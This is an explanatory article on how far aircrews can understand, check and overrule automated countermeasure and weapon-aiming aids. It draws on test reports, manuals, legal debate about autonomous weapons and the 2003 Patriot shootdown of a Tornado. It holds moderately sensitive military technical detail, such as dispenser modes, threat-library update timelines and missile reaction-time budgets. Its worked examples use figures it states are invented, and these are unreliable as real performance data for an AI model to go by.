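# Human oversight of automated defensive and weapon-aiming aids in military aircraft

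## What the aids do and what it means to oversee them

Military aircraft carry aids that do part of the crew's work in combat. A defensive aid warns of threats, such as a radar or an approaching missile, and proposes or carries out a response. The response may be flares, chaff (a cloud of radar-reflecting strips), jamming or a new route. A weapon-aiming aid uses sensor, position and aircraft data to compute where a weapon will go or when to release it. Overseeing these aids means that the crew can understand and check what the aids do, and overrule them where necessary. How far a crew can do this depends on the aid, its settings and often the few seconds available.

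A hypothetical flight shows both kinds of aid at work. A gunship, a transport aircraft that carries side-firing guns, is circling a road at night. The sensor operator holds a camera on a parked truck that friendly troops have asked the aircraft to hit. A computer has used the camera's direction and the aircraft's position to calculate where the truck is and where a shell would land. Two symbols on a display are moving toward each other, and the weapon operator is waiting for them to meet. Then a tone sounds and a recorded voice announces a missile on the left. Flares are already burning behind the wing, because twenty minutes earlier the pilot selected a mode in which the dispenser fires them without anyone on board pressing a button.

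The pilot turns hard, taking the aircraft off the path that the aiming calculation assumed. The symbols drift apart, and the weapon operator takes their hand off the switch. No missile arrives. It may have followed the flares, or the warning may have been false, since a flash on the ground can trigger one. The crew has perhaps a minute to decide whether to resume the attack, and its only record of the threat is a line on the same display that raised the alarm.

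The pilot consented to the flares in advance by choosing a mode, but the weapon operator had not yet consented to the shot and could still refuse it.

### The crew, the sensors and the two chains

The real gunship closest to this one is the AC-130J Ghostrider. The U.S. Air Force's *AC-130J Ghostrider* fact sheet lists a crew of nine: two pilots, a combat systems officer, a weapon system operator, a sensor operator and four special mission aviators. In a single-seat fighter, one person does all the flying, watching and consenting.

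Several sensors supply data to the aids. A radar warning receiver picks up radar signals that reach the aircraft and compares them with a threat library, the stored data that link a signal to its source. DOT&E's *AN/APR-39E(V)2 Modernized Radar Warning Receiver (MRWR)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, covers a version for US Army aircraft that shows the crew a threat's location and operating mode and sounds a warning. A missile warning sensor detects the missile itself. According to DOT&E, the Army's older system uses ultraviolet sensors. A camera turret, a steerable mount with daylight and infrared cameras, gives the crew a picture and the computer a line of sight to whatever the cameras are pointing at.

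Two more instruments determine the aircraft's position. A satellite navigation receiver calculates it from timed radio signals. An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation and adds up the movements from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time. The AC-130J carries two inertial systems as well as satellite navigation. Its mission computer merges sensor, communication and threat information into one picture for the crew, a process called sensor fusion.

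This equipment works in two chains of steps. The defensive chain starts when a sensor detects a signal or a flash. Software then classifies it, an aid selects a response, and a dispenser, jammer or laser carries it out. Some aircraft have nearly the whole chain in one installation. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* describes a suite that identifies and locates radar threats for the crew and can respond to them with jamming, chaff or flares. On other aircraft the parts are separate. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System* describes a dispenser that uses data from the radar and missile warning equipment to determine the response.

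In weapon aiming, navigation equipment determines the aircraft's position, the camera turret or a set of coordinates provides the target's, and a computer calculates where the weapon would land given the aircraft's speed, height and heading. A crew member then consents to the weapon's release.

An error early in either chain carries through to the end. If the position is wrong, the computer will aim precisely at the wrong place, and if software mistakes a ground flash for a missile, the dispenser will promptly release countermeasures. The chains also interfere with each other, as when the gunship's turn spoiled its aim.

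### Four functions an aid can take over

"Automated" is too coarse a word for an aircraft like this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: gathering data, interpreting them, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and a single system can mix levels, as the gunship does.

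| Function | Flares | Gun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering data | Automatic | Shared: navigation runs by itself, the sensor operator steers the camera |
| Interpreting them | Automatic: software classifies the flash as a missile | Shared: the operator recognises the truck, the computer calculates its position |
| Choosing an action | Automatic, within the mode the pilot selected | The crew chooses target and weapon; the computer proposes the moment |
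| Carrying it out | Automatic | A crew member presses the switch |

If the pilot had picked a mode in which the flares wait for a button press, only the last row of the flare column would change. The crew would make the final decision to release the flares, but software would still have decided whether there was a missile. A person who presses the button because a warning light came on adds very little to that judgement, so their consent is only as reliable as the software's interpretation.

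The boundary between interpreting and choosing is also less firm than it looks in the table. According to Defense Daily's *RTX Completes Flight Testing Of AI-Powered Radar Warning Receiver*, the manufacturer Raytheon has flight-tested machine-learning software that senses, identifies and ranks threats. A ranking is formally an interpretation, but it is close to a decision when the pilot has time to deal with only one threat.

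Parasuraman and colleagues also caution that automation changes the work people do and can create new coordination demands on them. This applies to the whole aircraft. The gunship's flares fired automatically, but the crew had to work out, during an attack, why they had fired and whether the attack could continue.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about armed automation mostly uses a different vocabulary, which describes a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle from detection to action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without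 any human input. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the first two labels correspond roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories of US policy.

The gunship's gun plainly has a human in the loop. The flares are harder to classify. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in the law review article *The End of the Loop* that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control. If the loop includes switching the system on and steering the car, the driver is in it. If it covers only speed and following distance, the same driver is on it. Likewise, if the loop covers the whole flight, the pilot who chose the flares' mode is in it. If it covers only the time from flash to flare, the pilot is out of it, or at best on it with no time to act.

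The same hardware can also be labeled differently without any change in engineering. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop.

DiNapoli's more serious complaint is that the labels set no minimum for what the person contributes, so an inattentive operator counts as much as an alert one. He points to C-RAM, a US Army gun system that automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, so there is nominally a human in the loop, but the operator has very little time to act, and a former operator said the job was near the limit of human reaction. Human Rights Watch had seen the same problem, and counted a weapon with a human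 on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would also drop the labels. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons in 2023, and he objects that the loop language falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. Nobody can overrule a missile of the kind he describes once it has left the aircraft. A person normally controls the Phalanx, a ship's gun for defence against missiles and aircraft, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track. Horowitz counts that switch as human judgement. By making it, the person consents in advance to what the gun does, much as the gunship pilot does.

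Horowitz and DiNapoli disagree about the replacement term. Horowitz wants officials to talk about human judgement and responsibility, and reports that the US government has opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase suggests more supervision than many guided weapons receive. DiNapoli wants to adopt that phrase, but defines it as the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes, and rejects any requirement that a person be able to intervene. In practice their positions are closer than their terms suggest. Both accept that some systems will act with nobody able to stop them midway, so both put great weight on what people knew and decided beforehand.

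That argument is about policy. Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify the useful facts about a particular crew and aid: what the person knows, how much time they have and whether they can refuse.

### Three tests of real oversight

A crew has real oversight of an aid if it can tell what the aid is about to do, has evidence other than the aid's own output, and can stop the aid in time.

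DiNapoli sets out four published definitions of meaningful human control, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Center for a New American Security, the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross. All four call for a well-informed operator, and all but the Center's call for some means of intervening. None specifies that the operator's information must come from a source other than the machine. That omission matters in a cockpit because nearly everything the crew sees has passed through a computer.

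To predict what an aid will do, the crew must know its mode and what it has detected. An ordinary technical fault can keep them from learning what it has detected. In 2016, testers found signs of an integration problem between the AH-64E attack helicopter and the audio warnings of its new radar warning receiver, and DOT&E noted that the missing warnings could reduce the crew's awareness. With such a fault, the receiver may identify a radar correctly without the crew noticing, because they are looking outside the cockpit.

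Independent evidence is scarcer than the number of cockpit displays suggests. If the map, the target symbol and the weapon display all use the same position estimate, their agreement does not confirm that the estimate is right. The gunship's camera gives good evidence that the object is a truck, but much weaker evidence that the truck's computed coordinates are right, because the computer calculated them from the camera's direction and the aircraft's own position. A recognisable road junction or a description from the troops on the ground would be a better check on the coordinates. For the missile warning, a crew member who happened to be looking out of the left side might have seen a smoke trail, or might have seen nothing.

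Stopping an aid in time means stopping it before it does something irreversible. This is especially hard with defensive aids. Infrared missiles often stay hidden until someone fires them and "can strike in seconds", according to BAE Systems' *AN/AAR-57 Common Missile Warning System (CMWS)*, a manufacturer's page. Mobility Engineering's *Researchers Create New Test Station for Missile Warning System* notes that the CMWS can run without the crew's intervention once activated.

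The US Army pairs that warning system with a laser defence called CIRCM, which can start jamming before the crew is alerted. According to DOT&E, the warning system detects a probable threat and passes its track to the laser unit, which points at the threat and starts jamming it. Meanwhile, the warning system continues to evaluate whether the threat is real or a false alarm. The crew gets a sound and a symbol on the display only if the system declares the threat real, and the flares then go out as a second countermeasure. The laser may therefore be jamming something that turns out not to be a missile.

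During those seconds the crew fails all three tests, because it has no notice of the particular response, probably no evidence of its own, and no time to stop the laser. This breaches a literal reading of a principle in the human factors design standard of the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, that the user must be in control and the automation subservient. Even so, a confirm button seems undesirable, because briefly jamming a false alarm probably does little harm, while waiting for a person to agree could lose the aircraft. The opposite is true of the gun, because the crew had a minute or more and nobody can call back a shell fired at the wrong truck.

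Failing the test is therefore not enough to condemn an aid, but it means that any human judgement about the response came earlier, from whoever set the threshold for a "probable" threat, the testers who examined the result, and the pilot who switched the system on. The gunship's pilot had time to think when choosing the automatic mode and knew in general what the dispenser would do. But the pilot made that choice twenty minutes before the flash, and so approved a kind of response without being able to judge the flash itself.

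## Threat data: warning sensors, signal libraries and false alarms

A defensive aid can respond only after software classifies something as a threat. On the gunship, the pilot's choice of mode determined what happened after a missile warning, but the warning came from a series of measurements and comparisons that nobody on board could watch. Many of the errors a crew would most like to catch begin in that process.

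### From a received signal to a declared threat

Suppose that later in the same flight a ground radar sweeps across the gunship. The radar warning receiver first has to pick the radar's bursts of power out of the background noise. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes the next steps. The receiver reduces the bursts to measurements such as average frequency, pulse length and how often the pulses repeat. Software compares these with the threat library. A clear match identifies the radar, while partial and missing matches are recorded for analysts to review later.

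Operators once did this comparison by hand, using tables. Early receivers took a few measurements of each signal, and modern ones may take hundreds. Vedula and colleagues still call the method a "memory game" because it can recognise only signals that someone has already recorded.

The aid then ranks the threats it has identified. A radar guiding a missile would normally rank above one that is only searching. Finally, the aid shows the crew a symbol on a display and usually plays a sound.

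A receiver can miss a signal that is too weak or too unlike those it is programmed to recognize, and some newer radars are hard for conventional receivers to detect. The crew cannot tell when this happens, because an empty display can mean either that the area is clear or that the receiver has missed something.

Measurement becomes unreliable when signals overlap. Over a busy area, pulses from many transmitters arrive in one stream, and software has to sort them by transmitter. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from two British research institutes and the UK's defence laboratory, explains that this sorting can fail when a radar changes its settings from one pulse to the next, so one transmitter may look like several.

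Matching a signal to the library can fail in other ways. Two radars may be so similar that a signal fits both entries. Civilian transmitters increasingly share frequencies with radars, and some radar signals resemble commercial communications. The aid may label a friendly radar as hostile if the library has no entry for it or if a hostile entry is too broad. Some modern radars can also produce signals that nobody has recorded, so the library has no correct entry for them.

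An aid can identify a radar correctly but still rank it too low if it has the wrong distance or activity for it. The display can also fail. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, warns that unstable mission systems may force the pilot to reset them in flight, with possibly severe consequences in combat. There is no reliable count of these resets because the maintenance software cannot log them automatically and pilots have underreported them.

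A missile warning sensor detects light that may come from a rocket motor. Software must judge whether the source is a missile from the light's brightness, how it changes over time and its apparent movement. Atmospheric conditions also matter. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures*, a 2015 account of a Pentagon test organisation, describes a trial in northern Australia that recorded weapon firings in hot, humid air so that engineers could compare them with firings in drier places.

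### How old is the library?

Intelligence analysts and programmers produce threat libraries. The U.S. Army's *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* describes a unit that receives an overview of threats from the Defense Intelligence Agency and signal measurements from military intelligence centres. The unit then weighs the Army's priorities, users' comments and the limits of the equipment before writing the update. A library therefore partly reflects decisions about which threats matter most.

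Vedula and colleagues asked specialists how long the US Air Force takes to complete each step. "Fastest" here means an emergency update for a single radar or jammer.

| Step | Fastest | Typical | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | An hour or less | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Work out how to identify the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
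| Write the library update | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

Testing takes additional time, which the specialists estimate at about six months for a typical F-35 software update and a year for an F-16 update. Even in the best case, an update for one known threat takes weeks or months.

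The Air Force wants to deliver these updates much faster. Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded the wing responsible for them, said in 2023 that F-15s and B-52s had received theirs every three months. According to Breaking Defense (2023), his goal was three hours. In that time a front-line unit would have to send its recordings home, and people and AI software would have to analyse them, work out a response and produce new files in several formats. Losey (2024) reported in *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* that by June 2024 Koslov considered the goal within reach.

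Vedula and colleagues think even three hours would be too slow against the most adaptable radars, and argue for seconds to minutes. *The Need for Speed* (2026), an opinion article in the trade journal JED, similarly argues that Chinese electronic warfare systems adapt faster than the United States can distribute new libraries. Its evidence is threat briefings that readers cannot inspect.

But some of the slow steps are checks. Vedula and colleagues stress that a library's contents change how the aircraft behaves, and that engineers must fully validate those changes before anyone flies with the library. Programmers also told the researchers that when a proper fix to the aircraft's main software would take too long, they sometimes add a library entry as a workaround to make the system respond in a particular way. Such an entry may be useful, but a tester can't assume that it simply describes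 a radar.

The age of the library affects every identification, but the crew cannot see how. A pilot can find out when the library was last updated, but not which radars have changed since.

### Most warnings can be false even when the sensor is good

The trust a crew should place in a warning depends on how often real threats occur, as well as on the sensor. All the figures in the following example are invented.

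In 1,000 flight hours, a group of aircraft faces 2 missile launches. The warning sensor detects 95% of launches and gives one false alarm every 50 flight hours. On average, the crews therefore get 1.9 true warnings (2 × 0.95) and 20 false ones (1,000 ÷ 50), so about 9% of warnings are real (1.9 ÷ 21.9).

The sensor's 95% is the chance of a warning if there is a missile. The pilot who hears the tone needs the chance of a missile if there is a warning, which is 9%. In general, if L is the number of launches, d the share detected and F the number of false alarms over the same hours, then

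share of warnings that are real = dL ÷ (dL + F).

The share of warnings that are real depends heavily on L. With 20 launches per 1,000 hours, about 49% of the same aircraft's warnings would be real. With one launch in 5,000 hours, about 1% would be. The equipment and the tone in the headset would be identical in all three cases. A briefing on how dangerous the area is therefore gives a crew information about a warning that the sensor cannot provide.

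One way to reduce false alarms is to warn the crew only when a second sensor agrees with the first. Suppose the second sensor passes 95% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones, and that its errors are independent of the first sensor's. About 1.8 true warnings and 2 false ones then remain per 1,000 flight hours, so roughly 47% are real. But the second sensor also rejects some real warnings, which raises the share of launches missed from 5% to nearly 10%, or from one in every 10,000 flight hours to one in about 5,100.

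Whether that is a good trade depends on what the warning sets off. A false alarm that wastes a few flares does little harm, but one that makes a crew break off an attack or turn towards another danger does more. CIRCM, the Army's laser defence, in effect uses both settings. The laser acts on the less selective warning and the crew hears the more selective one, which limits the false alarms that might teach them to ignore the tone.

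It is hard to replace the invented numbers with real ones. The 2015 DOT&E account records more than 35 activities completed by the test centre in a year, many using devices that simulate a missile's light for a warning sensor, but it gives no false-alarm rates. Simulated launches mainly measure detection. To measure false alarms, testers have to fly for many hours over fires, factories and other ordinary sources of light and heat.

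In published sources, "false alarms" sometimes refers to equipment faults reported in error. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’* mentions a significant number of these "built-in test" false alarms in the F-15's defensive suite. They can't be used to estimate how often the suite warns of missiles that aren't there.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

The increase from 9% to 47% depended on the sensors making independent errors. If two infrared sensors look at the same burning building, both may report a missile, and the second report adds almost no information.

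Suppose 5 of the 20 false alarms come from sources that always trigger both sensors. All 5 produce warnings, as do 10% of the other 15, for a total of 6.5 false warnings instead of 2.

| Arrangement (invented figures, per 1,000 hours) | True warnings | False warnings | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Two sensors, 5 shared false alarms | 1.8 | 6.5 | 22% |

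Combining sensors loses most of its benefit if a quarter of the false alarms have a common cause. Sensors that work on different principles are safer to combine, but even these can share a power supply, a processor or a navigation error.

Sensor fusion can also count one report twice. After the first sensor's warning, the odds of a real missile are 1.9 to 20, or 0.095. The second sensor confirms 95% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, so its confirmation multiplies the odds by 9.5, to about 0.9, which is the 47% probability given earlier. If the second sensor's report reaches the computer both directly and through a data link from another aircraft that has passed it on, the software may treat the two copies as separate confirmations. It then multiplies the odds by 9.5 again and calculates a probability of about 90%. The correct figure is still 47%, because the second copy adds no new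 evidence.

Software can guard against this by keeping track of where each report came from. White and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. Their receiver recorded each radar pulse on four channels at once, so to avoid counting one pulse as four, they treated recordings that arrived within two millionths of a second of each other as the same pulse. Matching reports from different aircraft is much harder because they arrive late, in different formats and often without their history.

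Joining sensors together also brings a risk of software faults. According to ExecutiveGov, DOT&E found that a laser defence with six infrared warning sensors performed poorly in the theatre of operations because of flaws in the software that connects several sensors to the rest of the system. The Army paused plans to install it on two types of helicopter.

### The Tornado shot down in 2003

A well-documented case of a wrong threat classification involved a ground-based system. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. The missile crew who made the decision faced the same sequence of detection,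 classification and display that aircrew face.

The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards the crew. The system's computer identified such missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

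The crew checked the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts a friendly aircraft to reply automatically. The Tornado didn't reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and fired. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction.

Ground staff tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The inquiry thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and learned that some such failures might not show in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and nothing suggested a fault.

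The Patriot battery did not have the codes loaded for an unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought it likely that a better picture would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

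The missing reply was one of the features the Patriot system used to identify a hostile missile. The crew got the same result when they interrogated the track, so the check gave them little evidence that the classification didn't already contain. A reply would have been strong evidence of a friendly aircraft, but the lack of one was much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

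Waiting could have given the crew some independent evidence. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

The American and British accounts emphasise different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, gives US Central Command's view that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed on both points, but also listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause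 was to blame. That seems right, because a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, and tighter classification criteria might have done so too.

The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure. Procedures for flying with a broken IFF already existed in 2003, but the Tornado's crew could not follow them without knowing that theirs was broken.

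### What changes when a classifier learns from examples

The Pentagon still has trouble telling threats apart. Peck (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, that the department was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. For aircraft, researchers have been working on classifiers that learn from labelled examples to identify signals, instead of comparing measurements with entries written by a person.

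A learned classifier can pick up patterns that no one thought to put into a library, but it may not reveal when a signal is unfamiliar. A library system shows when it finds no match. An ordinary neural network divides its score among the classes it was trained on, so it gives even a completely new radar the name of a known one, sometimes with a high score. *C²T-OpenMax* (2026), a paper on recognising individual WiFi transmitters, notes that simple confidence scores can stay overconfident on unknown samples.

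Several research groups therefore test whether a classifier can also recognise that a signal is new. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested this on radar echoes from twelve types of aircraft, with jamming mixed into the signals. Nine types were treated as known and three as unknown. The system accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft as known and was 96.29% accurate on the known types. Its score for telling known from unknown was 90.53%, where guessing would score 50%. Given one known and one unknown example, it would therefore rate the unknown one as less familiar about nine times in ten. A crew would most need to know how many unknown aircraft the system labels as known types at the chosen threshold, and neither the acceptance rate nor the overall score gives that number.

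Weak signals also make transmitters harder to identify. White and colleagues trained networks to tell apart twelve radio transmitters of the same model, bought in one batch, by tiny differences in their hardware. When the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, the best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. At ten times, it scored 0.71 on one kind of pulse and 0.57 on the other, and when signal and noise were equally strong, it performed about as well as guessing.

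These results come from favourable conditions. The transmitters stood in a chamber built to suppress echoes, and the networks were trained and tested on recordings from one receiver channel in one session. The researchers also chose the final version of each network by its results on the test data, which tends to raise the score slightly. Because a network may learn the quirks of a particular receiver or session and fail later, they also made recordings on a second day, and with the transmitters heated, but have not yet tested the networks on them.

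A classifier can also leave a signal unlabelled when its confidence is low. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built one for radar pulses, with British defence funding, and tested it on two sets of synthetic signals. When it had to label every pulse, it was right for 86.4% of them in one set and 95.2% in the other. When it left out the least certain pulses, about a fifth of the total, accuracy on the rest rose to 95.0% and 99.7%, with the largest gain for the faintest signals. Rabie and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the classifier itself better. The crew still has an unidentified signal, and the designer has to decide whether to show it as "unknown" or hide it.

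Withholding low-confidence answers works only if the classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabie and colleagues compared their own method of calculating confidence with another on very weak signals. The two methods separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well on one set of pulses, but theirs was clearly better on the other. A confidence score that is reliable on one collection of signals may therefore be less reliable on another.

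A laboratory score can also hide the effect of the base rate. White and colleagues used up to 1,000 pulses from each transmitter, so each transmitter appeared roughly equally often, but threats in flight are usually rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier recognises 98% of hostile signals and mistakes 2% of harmless ones for hostile. If 10 signals in 10,000 are hostile, it will raise about 10 true warnings and 200 false ones.

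Libraries and neural networks are also updated differently. An engineer can add an entry to a library without changing the others, although the new entry may overlap an old one. Training a network on new signals can make it perform worse on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rabie and colleagues avoid this by reserving part of the network for each group of signals and freezing it, but the system then has to apply the right part to each incoming pulse.

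The most ambitious version of the idea is called cognitive electronic warfare. In flight, the aircraft would analyse an unfamiliar signal, update its own equipment and respond. Vedula and colleagues recommend working towards this because they see no other way to keep pace. It would also remove the weeks in which people now examine an update, so the problems they catch today would have to be found either in testing beforehand or in flight.

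### Faster intelligence over Iran

Crews also receive threat data from outside the aircraft, and in 2026 the United States used AI to deliver it faster during Epic Fury, its operation against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the system to a Senate subcommittee on 12 May (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). From the operation's first day, a small team used AI tools to take Top Secret intelligence on Iranian threats, convert the relevant parts to the lower Secret level and send them to aircraft cockpits and the ground stations of Reaper drones. Conley said the tool took two to three seconds to do what would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

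Half an hour is a long delay when warning a crew about a mobile missile launcher. Faster warnings plausibly help, because a crew warned within seconds can change its route, but a warning is useless once the aircraft has flown past.

Conley said the team had put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", but the published remarks don't break down the earlier 20 to 30 minutes, so it is harder to tell what checking disappeared along with the delay. Much of that time may have gone to handling data rather than checking it. Colonel Gary Brock, an Army electronic warfare official quoted by Breaking Defense, complained that his side spends "an inordinate amount of time" on the systems that control the movement of data between classification levels. If the tool mainly removed queues and retyping, the crews lost little checking.

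Some of the time people spent preparing these reports may have gone on judgement, though. A person can notice that the position is several hours old, that two reports describe the same launcher, or that the summary has dropped a warning about an uncertain source. Nobody can weigh a report properly in two or three seconds, so any people who still check the content must set rules in advance, sample the output or correct errors after the crew has seen them.

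Crews may also count the same evidence twice. A symbol from national intelligence and a warning from the aircraft's own receiver are often separate pieces of evidence, but if the intelligence came from an earlier report by the same aircraft, the crew would be seeing its own warning a second time. Removing secret details during conversion could make this harder to detect, since the source of a report is often what analysts most need to protect.

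Conley also told the senators that the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. Seck doesn't describe the data, so the claim rests on Conley's testimony. To support it, the command would need to show which warnings changed a crew's route and what would probably have happened otherwise. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) cites a count of 45 Reapers lost in the operation by 13 August, about a quarter of the fleet. This count doesn't show whether the tool saved aircraft, because losses might have been higher without it and the count doesn't separate drones whose crews had received its warnings from those whose crews had not.

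## Defensive aids: from a warning to a countermeasure

Once a defensive aid has declared a threat, the remaining decisions are which response to make and whether to make it. The gunship's pilot made both twenty minutes in advance by selecting a mode. What that mode permits depends on the dispenser, its data file and the aircraft, and a crew can get it wrong even when the switch is clearly labelled.

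The AN/ALE-47, a dispenser that ejects flares and chaff, is a useful example because it is common. BAE Systems counts more than 4,000 of them on 37 types of aircraft in 30 countries.

### From the warning to the flare

*TM 1-1520-240-10*, the operator's manual for the US Army's CH-47 transport helicopter, describes how the dispenser turns a missile warning into a flare launch. A missile detector reports a threat to the programmer, the dispenser's central computer. The programmer works out a response and sends firing commands to two sequencers, one for each side of the helicopter. A sequencer finds a magazine with the right kind of flare and fires the flare with an electrical pulse. The sequencers also count the remaining flares and report misfires.

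The programmer takes its responses from a mission data file, which the user can rewrite. The file covers the types of flare on board, the order of release and the number. Someone on the ground therefore decides the details of each response before the flight.

The mode determines how the crew and the programmer share the rest. *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a 2012 brochure from Symetrics Industries, then the dispenser's main US contractor, describes the first three modes below. The fourth, bypass, is a backup in case the programmer fails.

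| Mode | Who judges the threat | Who chooses the response | Who consents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Crew | Crew, from stored programs | Crew, at the time |
| Semi-automatic | Software | Software | Crew, at the time |
| Automatic | Software | Software | Crew, in advance, by selecting the mode |
| Bypass | Crew | Crew, without the stored programs | Crew, at the time |

According to the brochure, the dispenser "consents to release" in automatic mode, but the crew gives that consent, as with the gunship's flares.

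### Two meanings of "semi-automatic"

In the brochure's semi-automatic mode, the system releases countermeasures only after the crew consents. The CH-47 manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, defines the mode differently, using identical wording for the SEMI and AUTO switch positions. Both allow manual release, and both allow automatic release on a detected threat "without operator action". This is unlikely to be a misprint, because a maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, also describes automatic release in both modes.

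A note elsewhere in *TM 1-1520-240-10* points to the reason by attributing the automatic release in SEMI to "current programming". The software loaded at the time determined what the switch position did, and a later load could change that while the label stayed the same.

Automatic release also depends on a second switch, which connects the missile detector to the dispenser. With that switch off, the dispenser releases nothing by itself in AUTO. The CH-47's dispenser takes no input from a radar warning receiver, so AUTO on this helicopter responds only to threats the missile detector can sense.

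The TMS-DMS-CMS Usage Guide, written for players of an F-16 flight simulator, describes a third arrangement. It is not an official manual and is weak evidence about the real aircraft, but it shows how complicated consent can become. In SEMI mode, the simulated system gives a voice message for each threat, and one press of a switch releases one program of chaff and flares. AUTO mode also needs a press before it releases anything, but that press counts as standing consent. If the pilot changes to manual mode and later returns to AUTO, the consent still applies, so the dispenser will respond to the next detected threat without another press, even if the pilot has forgotten the first one.

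These differences matter most to crews who change aircraft, because a pilot can read the switch correctly and still expect the wrong response. Suppose a pilot used to the brochure's version moves to the CH-47 and selects SEMI while flying low over a refuelling point, expecting to approve any flare release. A false alarm would then drop burning flares near fuel and people. A CH-47 pilot who moves the other way may select SEMI, hear a warning and turn hard, expecting flares that never come, and the aircraft could be lost.

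Training that covers only the switch positions won't prevent either error. For the software on board, the crew needs to know which sensors can trigger a release, whether the next release needs a button press, and how to withdraw permission. When the CH-47's dispenser starts up, it displays the version number of its mission data file, according to *TM 1-1520-240-10*. A crew can use the number to confirm that the expected file is loaded, but they can learn what SEMI does with that file only from a briefing.

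### How many seconds the crew has

The main argument for advance consent is how little time there is to respond. In this example, which uses invented figures, a missile flies at a steady 500 metres per second. The warning system takes 1.5 seconds to declare it a threat, the crew takes 2 seconds to respond, and the countermeasure needs 1.5 seconds to take effect.

| | Launch from 3 km | Launch from 2 km |
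| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile's flight time | 6 s | 4 s |
| Left after declaring the threat and allowing for the countermeasure | 3 s | 1 s |
| Left if the crew also takes 2 s to consent | 1 s | None: 1 s too late |

The three steps take 5 seconds in total, during which the missile travels 2.5 km. The crew can therefore give consent at the time only if the missile comes from farther away than that. From 3 km they have a second to spare, but from 2 km they must consent in advance or not at all.

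The spare second at 3 km depends on the pilot reacting within two seconds. That is plausible for a pilot who is expecting the tone and has a thumb near the switch. A pilot who is talking on the radio may take four seconds, which is too late from 3 km as well.

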